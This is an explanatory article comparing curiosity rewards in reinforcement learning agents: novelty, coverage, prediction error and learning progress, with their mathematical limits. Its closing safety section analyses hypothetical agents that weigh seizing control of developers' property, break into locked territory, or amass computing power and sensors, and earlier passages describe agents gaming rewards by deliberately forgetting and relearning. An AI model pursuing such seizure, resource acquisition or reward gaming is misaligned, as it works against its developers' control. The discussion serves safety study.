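# Curiosity rewards that run out and curiosity rewards that do not: learning progress versus novelty seeking in AI agents

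## What curiosity rewards are and why it matters whether they run out

A curiosity reward is a number that an artificial agent computes from its own experience and learns to maximize. Depending on the design, the number is high when the agent meets something unfamiliar, when its predictions are wrong, or when its predictions improve. Researchers class curiosity rewards as intrinsic rewards, and call the reward for success at an assigned task extrinsic. Designers add intrinsic rewards when the task alone would give the agent too little to learn from. Some of these rewards fall to zero once the agent has learned what it can, while others continue as long as there is somewhere new to go or something random to look at.

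### Reinforcement learning and sparse tasks

Curiosity rewards are used in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves by trial and error. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and acts, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that links observed states to actions. Learning changes the policy to increase the total future reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many agents also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the total reward still to come, and reinforce actions that raise this estimate. In games and mazes, the interaction is usually divided into episodes, and the environment resets after each one.

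In many tasks, almost every reward is zero. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested an extreme case, a simulated maze of nine rooms in which the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a single point for reaching it. Agents with only that reward did not find the goal in any trial, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach the goal every time.

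The usual way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

r = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β can be small. In a side experiment on five Atari games with rare rewards, Burda and colleagues set it to 0.01 without tuning, and scores improved in four of the five. Even at that weight, the intrinsic term is the agent's only reward until the first extrinsic reward arrives. Barto stresses that the learning process treats both terms alike, since it receives only a number. Habits the agent learns from curiosity therefore end up in the same policy as those it learns from the task.

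### Five rewards in one room

Suppose a robot shares a room with four objects. It has pushed a wooden block so often that it can always predict how it will slide. A box with a latch is new but learnable. A mechanical puzzle is still too hard. A television shows random static. The set-up follows a diagram in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) that plots prediction error over time for one easy activity, one unlearnable one and two learnable ones.

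A novelty reward is higher for states the agent has seldom visited. The simplest version counts visits to each state and shrinks the reward as the count rises. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) points out that such a count does not reflect how actions change the state. At first, the reward draws the robot to the box, the puzzle and the television alike. Its later effect depends on what the designer treats as a state. If a state is the robot's position, rewards shrink everywhere as the room becomes familiar, but if it is the full camera image, the television supplies a new state with every frame. A variant called episodic novelty restarts the count in each episode, so even the block earns a reward again after a reset.

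Coverage rewards reward an agent for spreading its visits evenly over as many states as possible. Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, describes the goal as uniform long-run coverage of the state space. The robot would begin with the objects it has neglected and then keep returning to all four, including the block, because any object it abandoned would get less than its share of visits. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) adds that further visits to well-explored places bring progressively smaller gains. This makes another visit to the block less attractive, but the robot would still keep returning to it.

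With a prediction-error reward, the robot gets reward when it wrongly predicts what happens next. The box, the puzzle and the television static all give reward at first. Once the robot understands the latch, the box stops giving reward, but the puzzle and the static continue to.

Learning progress is the recent fall in the agent's prediction error on some part of its world. The robot makes no progress on the block, which it already predicts without error, or on the television, where its error never falls. It works on the box until it has mastered it. Oudeyer and colleagues expect such an agent then to move to whatever has become learnable in the meantime, possibly because of the skill it just learned, so the puzzle may come next. The robot can't know where it can make progress without trying, so systems of this type choose activities partly at random, favoring those that have recently shown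 progress. This means the robot still watches the television occasionally.

Competence progress applies the same idea to goals. It is the recent change in the agent's success rate at a goal it has set itself, such as opening the box. In this room it produces nearly the same order of activities as learning progress. But the two can differ, since a robot might learn to predict how the puzzle moves in someone else's hands and still fail to solve it.

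| Reward | Pays most at first | Pays most after long practice |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Box, puzzle, television | Television if every image counts as a state; otherwise little anywhere |
| Coverage | Box, puzzle, television | Whatever the robot has lately neglected; mostly the television if every image counts as a state |
| Prediction error | Box, puzzle, television | Television and puzzle |
| Learning progress | Box | Nothing, or the puzzle if it has become learnable |
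| Competence progress | Opening the box | Nothing, or solving the puzzle if that has come within reach |

### The noisy TV problem

The noisy TV problem gets its name from the fourth object in the room, the television. An agent rewarded for surprise or novelty can spend its time on a source of randomness from which it will never learn anything. The television may already be on, or the agent may hold the remote control and produce the noise itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the failure to confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects.

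Burda and colleagues recreated the thought experiment by adding a television to their nine-room maze, along with an action that changed its channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long runs. The researchers also noted that the problem does not require true randomness. A process that follows rules looks just as unpredictable if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple for the process, or the agent cannot see the relevant causes, as with the robot and the puzzle.

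One early remedy was to compute prediction errors only on features that the agent's own actions can influence. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this works when the television runs by itself but fails when the agent holds the remote. Coverage rewards are also vulnerable to randomness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a three-state world in which every policy that maximises the evenness of its visits picks an uninformative random state and stays there.

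*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that agents rewarded for novelty or prediction error are prone to getting stuck on noise, while agents rewarded for learning progress are not. A recent test supports a weaker claim. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 binary pixels, and in the other half, the pattern was random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured each agent's average prediction error on the learnable half, where lower is better. A reward for raw error drew the agent into the noisy half within a few thousand steps and left an error of 7.11. A reward for exact visit counts gave 5.59. Rewarding the drop in error after a single training step gave 2.94, but a random walk did better, at 2.35. Random walks are strong competitors on a small grid without obstacles.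 Bhaskara and Wang attribute the weak result for one-step progress to measurement, since a single noisy sample is a poor guide to whether a prediction is improving. Their method, which learns how much error is irreducible at each place and subtracts it, reached 1.86.

In the same test, the results depended heavily on the designer's choice of state. Random network distillation is a novelty reward in which one network learns to imitate the output of a second, fixed random network, so the mismatch is large for unfamiliar inputs. With this reward, the final error was 2.22 when the input was the agent's position and 6.84 when it was the pixels.

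### From rewarding error to rewarding improvement

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in his early work on curious agents. According to *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010), the first curious agents dated from 1990 and received reward in proportion to their model's prediction error. An agent was meant to get "bored" and move on as its model learned to predict each situation. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explained that in a world with random elements, the agent instead fixes on the parts it can never predict and keeps receiving reward even though its model has no prospect of improving. The 1991 system earned reward for changes in the estimated reliability of its predictions, added directly to any extrinsic reward.

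Schmidhuber tested the new system in a world of 100 states that reacted partly by rule and partly at random. The system's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 grid, where rewarding progress did slightly worse than moving at random. The methods differed, which may partly explain the gap. The 1991 system used a separate module that learned to estimate reliability, whereas Bhaskara and Wang compared the error on one sample before and after one update.

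Roboticists then found a second difficulty, which is that a robot's prediction error can fall without any learning. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, give the example of a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its error drops sharply, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, solved this by measuring progress only among similar situations, and tried the method on a physical robot on a baby's play mat. They also warned that a robot that seeks maximal error might discover that running fast into a wall produces an unpredictable bounce, and keep doing it.

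Oudeyer and Kaplan also sorted these rewards into classes. Knowledge-based rewards, which include novelty, prediction error and learning progress, compare what the agent predicted with what it observed. Competence-based rewards compare a goal the agent set itself with what it achieved. Both kinds normally change as the agent learns. A third class, which they call morphological, depends only on relations among current signals, such as whether sound and movement coincide, and does not change as the agent learns. Later classifications use different categories. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses prediction, state coverage and competence. Under competence it includes empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent's actions have over its future states. Empowerment does not run out with mastery either, because it rewards having influence whether or not the agent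 is still learning.

### One skill, or everything

A robot that watches static forever does little harm beyond wasting electricity, so the safety concern is about more capable agents. If an agent is always rewarded for gaining more, training might produce a policy that keeps gaining skills, territory or resources and never reaches a point where it has enough. Acquisitive pressure is the incentive to keep acquiring in this way, whether it comes from the reward itself or from what the policy learned in training.

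Milder forms of this behaviour appear in simple games. Burda and colleagues found that agents with only a curiosity reward learned to avoid dying, although the reward included no penalty for death, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In two-player Pong with a curious agent on both sides, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator. These results show that an open-ended reward can make an agent prolong its activity without anyone having asked for it. They do not show a drive to survive, since an agent whose restarts were full of surprises would have had no reason to avoid dying.

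A reward that ends with mastery does not necessarily stop an agent from exploring, because it may end for only one skill. An agent is satiated per skill when the reward for one skill or region has fallen to zero, even if rewards remain elsewhere. It is satiated overall when no activity within its reach gives any more intrinsic reward. Kaplan and Oudeyer (2007), in *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation*, describe a toddler who bangs a toy car on the floor, loses interest, and walks over to tear up a magazine. The toddler is satiated with the car but not overall. Hunger, by contrast, involves a homeostatic reward, which an agent receives for bringing an internal need back to a set level and which then stops until the need returns. Kaplan and Oudeyer repeat the psychologist Robert White's 1959 objection to treating exploration as a drive of this sort, which is that the general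 tendency to explore is never satiated.

Schmidhuber gave a cleaner example in 2010. In a world of red and blue boxes, every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds noise. Each red box gives a reward only once, so the agent learns to open the next unopened red box. If there are a hundred red boxes, it reaches overall satiation after opening the last one, but it never reaches satiation if the world keeps supplying more.

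Real environments may come closer to offering an endless supply of information. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes a "curse of curiosity". The information needed to identify an environment completely is typically infinite or too large to gather, so an agent that collects it indiscriminately may spend its lifetime on irrelevant facts. Rewarding learning progress filters out noise but not trivia, because learning a useless regularity earns as much reward as learning a useful one. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) suggests that a separate novelty term becomes redundant if learning progress never stagnates, because continued progress already requires information the model has not yet captured. On that view, an agent that maximises learning progress over a long horizon already has a reason to explore. Its reward may still run out while most of the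 world remains unmastered, because its model cannot learn any more. Using a larger model in the same environment would restore the reward.

Whether the choice between these rewards matters for safety depends on three questions. The first is whether a reward that ends skill by skill lowers the incentive to acquire or only redirects the agent to the next thing it has not mastered. Even full satiation removes only the intrinsic term from the sum, and the extrinsic reward may carry its own incentive to acquire. The second is how much performance suffers, since an agent that stops exploring early may miss a distant goal that it would have found by continuing. The third is whether the agent still stops at the same point after training, when its policy may run without the reward. For example, an agent that learned the rule "open the next unopened red box" could keep opening boxes in a new room even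 when it can learn nothing more from them, because the rule does not depend on learning.

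## Mathematical analysis: when each reward falls to zero

A curiosity reward can run out in two senses. The reward for one more visit, or one more hour of practice, may shrink towards zero, or the total an agent can collect over its lifetime may have an upper limit. The two need separate calculations because a shrinking reward can still add up to an unlimited total.

### Count bonuses

The standard novelty reward depends only on N, the number of times the agent has visited a state, including the current visit:

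count bonus = 1 / √N

The square root comes from statistics. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent's uncertainty about what happens in a state shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, so the bonus shrinks at the same rate as the uncertainty. The 100th visit earns 0.1 and the 10,000th earns 0.01.

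The total reward from repeated visits to a state, 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + ..., grows without limit. It is about 18.6 after 100 visits and 198.5 after 10,000, and approximately 2√N − 1.46 after N visits. An agent that divides T steps evenly among K states collects about 2√(KT) in total, so four times as many states give twice the reward for the same number of steps. The average reward per step, about 2√(K/T), still falls to zero as T grows.

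*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* shows how little an agent's total reward or long-run average reward reveals about its behaviour. Its example is a machine whose alarm may ring once, after a delay the agent does not know, or may stay silent forever. The agent's first action permanently commits it to one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns at once whether the alarm will ring, but a display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on, and its digits and colours respond to button presses in a way the agent already understands. With a count bonus, every policy earns an infinite total and a long-run average of zero, so all policies are equal on both measures. But over any fixed period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus chooses play mode, because the display offers more variety.

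A shrinking count bonus loses its influence on an agent only if the agent has other rewards to pursue, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. Suppose an agent has visited each of 100 rooms about 10,000 times and has no other reward. It still does best by going to the room it has visited least, even though the visit earns only 0.01. Now suppose it can also earn a task reward of 1, and that each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. All its future count bonuses combined are worth about 1, the same as a single task reward.

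### Why learning progress has a limit

Learning progress on a single item, such as predicting the latch on a box, is the error before practice minus the error after it:

progress at step t = e(t) − e(t+1)

If the robot's error on the latch runs 10, 6, 3, 1, 1, its rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 0, which add up to 9. Each intermediate error enters the sum once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

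total progress = first error − last error

Errors cannot fall below zero, so the total reward cannot exceed the first error. If part of the error is irreducible noise, the limit is lower by that amount. For competence progress, the total reward from each goal cannot exceed 1, because a success rate can rise only from 0 to 1.

For a fixed list of items, the overall limit is the sum of the separate limits. An agent that maximises its summed progress therefore maximises the total reduction in its errors, which is the total knowledge it gains. This objective gives it no reason to stop while something learnable remains. The limit also rises with the number of learnable things, because the telescoping argument caps only the reward from each one. Four boxes like the one above offer a total of 36, and unlocking a door with forty such boxes behind it is worth up to 360 to the agent.

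When discounting makes later rewards count for less, the total still cannot exceed the first error, and the agent earns more by learning sooner. It gains nothing by deliberately forgetting, because it loses as much reward by forgetting as it regains by relearning, and the regained reward comes later, when it counts for less. This holds only if the agent's reward includes the loss from forgetting, and common versions of the reward leave it out.

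Once every item has reached its lowest possible error, every action gives a reward of zero. All policies are then equally good, so the reward gives the agent no reason to either keep practising or stop. A designer who wants the agent to stop at that point needs to add something, such as a small penalty for acting.

The limit also depends on counting each item once. Bhaskara and Wang define progress over the agent's whole history. After each training update, they add up the change in error across all past visits, so a place the agent has visited three times counts three times. Without discounting, this sum also telescopes, but it leaves the error at each visit minus the error at the end of training, added up over all visits. For the latch, the result is 9 + 5 + 2 + 0 = 16 instead of 9. Slow learning raises the total, because the agent makes more visits while its error is still high. If the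 reducible part of the error falls as 1/√N, a common rate in statistics, the total grows without limit, as it does with a count bonus, even though the reward for a single visit still shrinks to zero.

### Information gain and rewards designed to fade

Some agents keep explicit probabilities for the different ways their world might work and update them with each observation. Information gain measures how much an observation changes those probabilities. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* defines learning progress as information gain and treats the drop in prediction error as an approximation of it.

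Expected information gain also has a limit, the agent's initial uncertainty. In the alarm example, the agent gives a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings, one quarter to the shortest delay, one eighth to the next, and so on. This uncertainty is exactly two bits, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves that the expected total gain is two bits in the long run under every policy. A policy that skips the inspection gains this information by waiting, because the longer the alarm stays silent, the less likely it is ever to ring. With any discounting, inspecting is better because it provides the information sooner. The information reward therefore favours learning the answer in this example, whereas the count bonus favoured the display.

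Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for rewards that fade by themselves, because a lasting intrinsic reward can pull the final policy away from the best solution to the task. Designers often deal with this by lowering the weight on curiosity by hand. They proved that the information-gain reward converges to zero as observations accumulate, provided that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true dynamics and some technical conditions hold. The agent's value estimates then converge to those of the task alone. In a noisy environment, a reward based on prediction error is not guaranteed to converge to zero.

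The fade can be very slow, however. In continuous environments, their rate is

n^(−1 / (2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions of the states and actions, and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. If α is 2 and there are two dimensions, a tenfold drop takes 1,000 times as many observations. With ten dimensions, it takes 10 million times as many. The rate assumes that the agent samples passively, and Caron and colleagues note that active exploration can sometimes improve on it. Even so, an agent in a complicated environment may spend its whole working life with a curiosity reward that is fading in theory and still influential in practice.

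The proof concerns fixed facts about how the world works, which an agent can learn once and keep. But an agent can keep gaining information about the current state of the world as that state changes. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fair die. Each throw resolves the uncertainty about which face came up, so each throw yields the same information gain, about 1.79 in natural-log units. An agent rewarded for this gain could keep throwing the die forever without learning anything about the die itself.

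### Pseudo-counts and the link between the two families

Plain counting works only if states recur. In a video game, the exact image on the screen seldom appears twice, so almost every count stays near zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a density model, which assigns a probability to each image based on the images so far. They compare the probability ρ that the model gives an image with the probability ρ′ that it gives after seeing that image once more. The pseudo-count is the tally that would have produced the same change:

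pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the probability rises from 5% to 5.94%. It would rise by the same amount if an image had appeared in 5 of 100 frames and then in 6 of 101, so the pseudo-count is 5, even if the agent has never seen that exact image before. In a test on the game *Freeway*, pseudo-counts grew roughly in line with the true counts but stayed well below them, so a bonus based on pseudo-counts lasts longer than one based on true counts. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus learned to reach 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

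The same model yields a measure of learning. Bellemare and colleagues call the rise in the logarithm of the probability, log ρ′ − log ρ, the prediction gain. They proved that, for models of a suitable kind,

information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1 / pseudo-count

In the example, the prediction gain is 0.17, the inverse pseudo-count is 0.2, and the bonus of 1/√5 is 0.45. As an image becomes familiar, the novelty reward and the information gain both shrink. In this setting, the novelty reward and the learning-progress reward are functions of the same quantity, but the novelty reward fades more slowly.

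This relation has two limits. First, a high pseudo-count guarantees that there is little left to learn, but a low one does not guarantee that there is much, because an unfamiliar image may contain nothing but noise. Second, the density model learns which images occur but not how actions lead from one to another, so its progress differs from that of a robot learning how a latch works.

A reward that fades quickly gives an agent less reason to explore. A bonus of 1/N adds up to only 5.2 after 100 visits and 9.8 after 10,000. J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng showed in 2009 that no algorithm with a bonus below a constant multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment. Bellemare and colleagues combined this with their own inequality and concluded that a reward proportional to immediate information gain explores too little to give the guarantee, whereas 1/√N is enough. These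 are worst-case results, and an agent with a fast-fading reward may still do well in a particular environment. But they show that a slower fade protects an agent against missing something important by keeping it exploring for longer.

### Rewards that renew, and worlds that do not end

In a finite, unchanging world, lifelong novelty rewards fade, as learning progress rewards do. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) calls this "vanishing intrinsic rewards" and lists it among the practical defects of novelty and prediction-error rewards, because an agent whose reward has decayed to zero has no further incentive to explore. Prediction error vanishes only where the world is predictable. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the best possible prediction of the random pixels still had an average error of about 7.07, so an agent rewarded for error could collect that amount on average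 at every step in the noisy half.

Episodic novelty, which restarts the count at every reset, was one response to the vanishing reward. In a maze of 100 rooms, an episode of 100 steps is just long enough for an agent to visit every room once. The episodic bonus gives 1 for each room, so the agent earns 100 per episode and 100,000 over 1,000 episodes. A lifelong bonus for the same walks adds up to about 6,180, and by the end each visit earns only 0.03. The episodic total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however well the agent knows the maze.

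The Never Give Up system combines both kinds of novelty. According to Yuan, it multiplies the episodic bonus by a lifelong-novelty factor that never drops below 1. The episodic bonus therefore continues at full strength after lifelong novelty has faded.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes another episodic reward, the elliptical bonus, for states that the agent represents as lists of numerical features. The bonus is large when an observation's features differ from the combinations seen earlier in the episode. If each state has a single feature of its own, the formula reduces to 1/(N + λ), where N counts earlier visits in the episode and λ is a small constant. The paper also notes that this bonus lacks the mathematical form known to leave the best policy for a task unchanged. Because the bonus renews at every reset, any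 distortion it causes can persist throughout training.

Coverage rewards have a different shape. Their usual formula is the entropy of the agent's state visits:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. Entropy is zero if the agent stays in one state and reaches its maximum, log K, if it divides its time evenly among K states. The reward at each step is −log p(s), where s is the current state. In a world of 100 states, the maximum average reward is log 100, or about 4.6 per step, and the agent earns it for as long as it keeps visiting all the states equally often.

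A larger world also affects the entropy and learning-progress rewards differently. Doubling the number of states adds 0.69 to the entropy reward at every future step, while doubling the number of learnable items doubles the total learning-progress reward, which the agent can collect only once. The learning-progress agent may gain more from new territory over a short period, but the entropy agent gains more over a long enough period because its extra reward keeps accumulating.

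Yuan's original goal for exploration was one that an agent can complete. He starts from the coupon collector's problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to obtain every coupon in a set. For 40 equally likely coupons, the average is about 171. By analogy, good exploration means visiting every state at least once in as few steps as possible. That number of steps is hard to optimise, so Yuan substitutes entropy, which is more tractable but gives the agent a task with no end.

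The contrast also fails in the other direction, because a learning-progress reward need not run out, as with Schmidhuber's red boxes. An agent that meets one new learnable box a day, each worth 9, can earn 9 a day indefinitely. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent can exhaust a fixed intrinsic objective, and that open-ended development also needs an expanding supply of challenges. Its examples are competing agents that evolve together and environments that a program generates as the agent goes along. Other learning agents are a particularly reliable source of new challenges, since each change in their behaviour makes them partly unpredictable again. Whether a learning-progress agent ever becomes satiated overall therefore depends on its surroundings as much as on its reward.

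### What removes the limit on learning progress

The telescoping argument holds only if the reward subtracts every loss of skill as well as adding every gain. Many systems instead use absolute progress, the size of the change in error regardless of its direction. If a robot's error falls from 10 to 2, rises back to 10 as it forgets, and falls to 2 again, signed progress gives 8 − 8 + 8 = 8. Absolute progress gives 8 + 8 + 8 = 24, and every further cycle of forgetting and relearning adds 16. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Episodic Memories for Robot Exploration of High-Dimensional Sensory Spaces* (2020), the robot estimates progress on each goal as tanh(|change in error|). The tanh function keeps the reward at any one moment between 0 and 1 but does not limit the total.

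The absolute value is useful because a skill that the agent is losing may need more practice, and signed progress would steer the agent away from it. If absolute progress only helps to choose the next goal, as on this robot, the agent may cycle among skills but has no incentive to lose one on purpose. That incentive arises when absolute progress is the reward that trains the policy, because the agent can then earn reward by deliberately forgetting and relearning a skill.

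Taking absolute values also brings back the noisy TV problem. A robot's error on random static fluctuates from one moment to the next, and the absolute changes add up over time instead of canceling out as signed changes do. If the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, the average absolute change stays at about 1.13 times their standard deviation. Averaging errors over longer periods reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

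Related rewards have the same flaw. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) distinguishes rewards for learning progress from rewards for the amount of learning, such as the size of the change in the model's internal weights. Weights can keep changing without any net improvement. *Subjective functions* (2025) points out that an agent rewarded for unsigned prediction errors will pursue goals that may turn out to be less rewarding than it expected. Rewarding changes in belief can also favour learning less. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* compares revealing four unknown bits at once with revealing only three of them, one after another. Information gain correctly favours the four bits. A reward for the absolute change in beliefs favours the three bits, because it gives 3 for the three smaller updates and 1.875 for the single large one.

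Even a signed reward can miss losses. The one-step version that Bhaskara and Wang tested does not subtract what the agent forgets between visits to an item, but it counts relearning on the next visit as progress. Its total therefore has no fixed limit. Bhaskara and Wang object to this version partly because it gives the agent no incentive to preserve what it has already learned. Their own history-based total does subtract losses, but each new visit adds another copy of the item to the sum, so a cycle of forgetting and relearning still produces a net gain.

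A changing environment causes the same problem even when the agent forgets nothing. Suppose a robot's joints wear, its error on a familiar movement rises from 1 to 6, and practice brings it back to 1. A reward that compares each error with the previous one is −5 and then +5. A reward based only on the effect of practice is +5 each time this happens. The designer may want that, since the robot does have something new to learn. Renewed reward also means that the robot's curiosity will last as long as its environment keeps changing.

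Measuring progress in the logarithm of the error removes the limit in another way. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* uses log error in the reward for its method, Learning Progress Monitoring. The sum still telescopes, but to log(first error / last error), which grows without limit as the last error approaches zero. Each halving of the error earns 0.69. Reducing an error from 1 to 0.001 earns 6.9, and reducing it from 0.001 to 0.000001 earns another 6.9, although the second improvement may have no practical use. Noise restores a limit because the error cannot fall below the noise level, so the unlimited totals come from the most predictable parts of the world, where predictions can keep improving. If the error falls as 1/N, the total grows slowly, reaching about 4.6 after 100 rounds of practice and 9.2 after 10,000. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the information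 gain is zero, but this result applies to individual updates and does not limit their sum.

A final problem can arise after the agent computes its reward. To keep training stable, programmers often rescale rewards by subtracting the current batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Rewards of 8, 4 and 0 become about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, and so do rewards of 0.008, 0.004 and 0. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that as episodes become more alike, a rescaled novelty reward can keep ranking them as though the differences mattered, even while overall coverage declines. The warning is about novelty, but the same arithmetic applies to learning progress. Near mastery, most of the remaining variation in measured progress is probably noise, which rescaling turns into a full-strength training signal. The article attributes the failure to the lack of a scale that persists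 from one policy update to the next. A fixed scale would preserve the thousandfold difference between the two sets of rewards above.

The table compares these rewards in a finite world that does not change. The last column gives the conditions that restart a faded reward or keep one going.

| Reward | Limit for one skill or state | Overall limit | What revives or sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong count bonus, 1/√N | Reward per visit falls to zero; total unlimited | Average per step falls to zero; total unlimited | New states, or random images that count as new states |
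| Prediction error | Falls to the noise level | Reaches zero only if nothing is random | Noise, forgetting, unfamiliar situations |
| Signed learning progress, with all losses subtracted | First error minus lowest reachable error | Sum of these limits over all learnable items | New learnable material or a larger model |
| Signed competence progress | 1 per goal | Number of achievable goals | New goals |
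| Information gain about fixed dynamics | Initial uncertainty about that part of the world | Total initial uncertainty | New unknowns |
| Episodic novelty | Fades within an episode | None across episodes | Every reset |
| State entropy | None | At most log K per step, with no end | Continued movement; more states raise the rate |
| Absolute learning progress | None | None | Forgetting and relearning, or noise |
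| Log-error progress | log(first error / noise level); none without noise | None if any item is perfectly predictable | Ever finer predictions |

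## Safety arguments: does a reward that runs out limit the drive to acquire more?

A limit on reward could make an AI agent safer by leaving it little to gain from taking risks. Suppose an agent can either cooperate with its developers or try to seize control of something they own. Cooperation gives it a share, s, of everything it could want. A successful seizure gives it everything (a value of 1), and a failed one gives it nothing. If the chance of success is p, the attempt is worth p on average, so the agent does better by cooperating whenever p is below s. An agent that gets 99% of what it wants by cooperating should refuse any attempt with less than a 99% chance of success. But if its satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources, and a seizure would bring a thousand times as many resources as cooperation, any chance of success above one in a thousand makes the attempt worthwhile.

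Hunger works similarly. Most people would steal food if they had no other way to eat, but someone who eats regularly seldom has a reason to.

Learning progress looks satiable in the same sense, because the reward for a skill ends once the agent masters it. But the calculation above applies only to an agent that has nearly everything it could want, and an agent that is satiated one skill at a time may be far from satiated overall.

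### Locked territory

Suppose an agent has mastered all 10 skills available in its workshop. Another 40 skills are behind a locked door, and learning each one gives a total learning-progress reward of 1. Getting through the door carries a penalty of 5, which could stand for energy, effort or the risk of damage.

staying = 0

opening the door = 40 × 1 − 5 = 35

The agent gains by opening the door. The cap on summed progress limits each skill to 1, but there are 40 of them. Being satiated with the first 10 skills even strengthens the incentive to open the door, because the agent can earn no more reward in the workshop. An agent that still earned reward from practising its old skills would have some reason to stay. If the attempt might fail and the agent loses the 5 either way, trying is still worthwhile when the chance of success is above one in eight.

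Discounting future rewards can limit the drive to acquire more, although satiation does not. If each skill takes 20 steps to learn and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, the 40 skills are worth about 4.5 to the agent now, so it leaves the door shut. If each skill takes only 10 steps, the skills are worth about 9.3, so the agent opens the door. An agent that learns faster therefore has a stronger incentive to acquire more.

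A fixed list of goals removes the incentive. If the designer rewards progress only on the 10 skills in the workshop, the 40 behind the door add no reward, and opening it yields −5. The list would have the same effect on an agent whose reward for practising those 10 skills never ran out, as long as practice needed nothing from outside. The agent might still open the door if a listed skill required a tool from the other side. If its reward can run out, it would never give up more than 10 in total for such things, because the list can never yield more than 10. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to learn anything the designer did not foresee, and designers often add curiosity rewards because they can't foresee what an agent will need to learn.

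### Which territory attracts which agent

A novelty agent would also open the door, but its reward would depend less on what was behind it. Suppose the 40 skills are 40 rooms, each counting as one new state. With the usual count bonus, the first visit to a room earns 1, so visiting every room once earns the novelty agent 40, whatever the rooms contain. The table shows each agent's gain after subtracting 5 for the door.

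| Contents of the 40 rooms | Learning-progress agent | Novelty agent, after one tour |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of rooms it has already mastered | −5 | 35 |
| Skills it can learn | 35 | 35 |
| Random static | −5 | 35, and more later if every image counts as a new state |
| Skills that are too hard for it | −5, unless it can first become more capable | 35 |

Both kinds of reward encourage an agent to explore territory it can learn from, but they differ on copies of territory it has already learned. A learning-progress agent gets no reward from a second warehouse that works exactly like the first, whereas a novelty agent that counts positions is rewarded for visiting both. A novelty agent that uses pseudo-counts would gain less from the second warehouse, since a familiar-looking room raises its estimate of how often it has been there. This difference is a good reason to prefer learning progress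 for anyone worried about an agent that spreads over more and more territory.

Territory that is too hard to learn can reverse the comparison. The novelty agent is rewarded just for entering it. The learning-progress agent earns nothing until it can learn, so if more memory or a faster computer would bring the 40 skills within reach, those resources are worth up to 35 to it. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that loses interest in data when making sense of them would take more effort than making sense of something else. An agent that weighs effort in this way will return to the hard rooms if computing power becomes plentiful enough. It may then be driven to acquire computing power more than space.

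### Making sure it has enough

Even an agent whose task ends might keep acquiring resources to make sure it has finished. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. However often the AI counts them, it can't be completely certain the total is right. If it has no other goal, even a tiny reduction in doubt is worth having, so it might keep building sensors and computers to check.

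A small penalty for acting can stop such an agent from checking further. If success is worth 1 and the agent is 99% sure of it, more checks that raise this to 99.9% are worth 0.009, so the agent skips them if they carry a penalty of 0.01. This safeguard weakens as the agent becomes more capable, because another round of checks may then incur almost no penalty.

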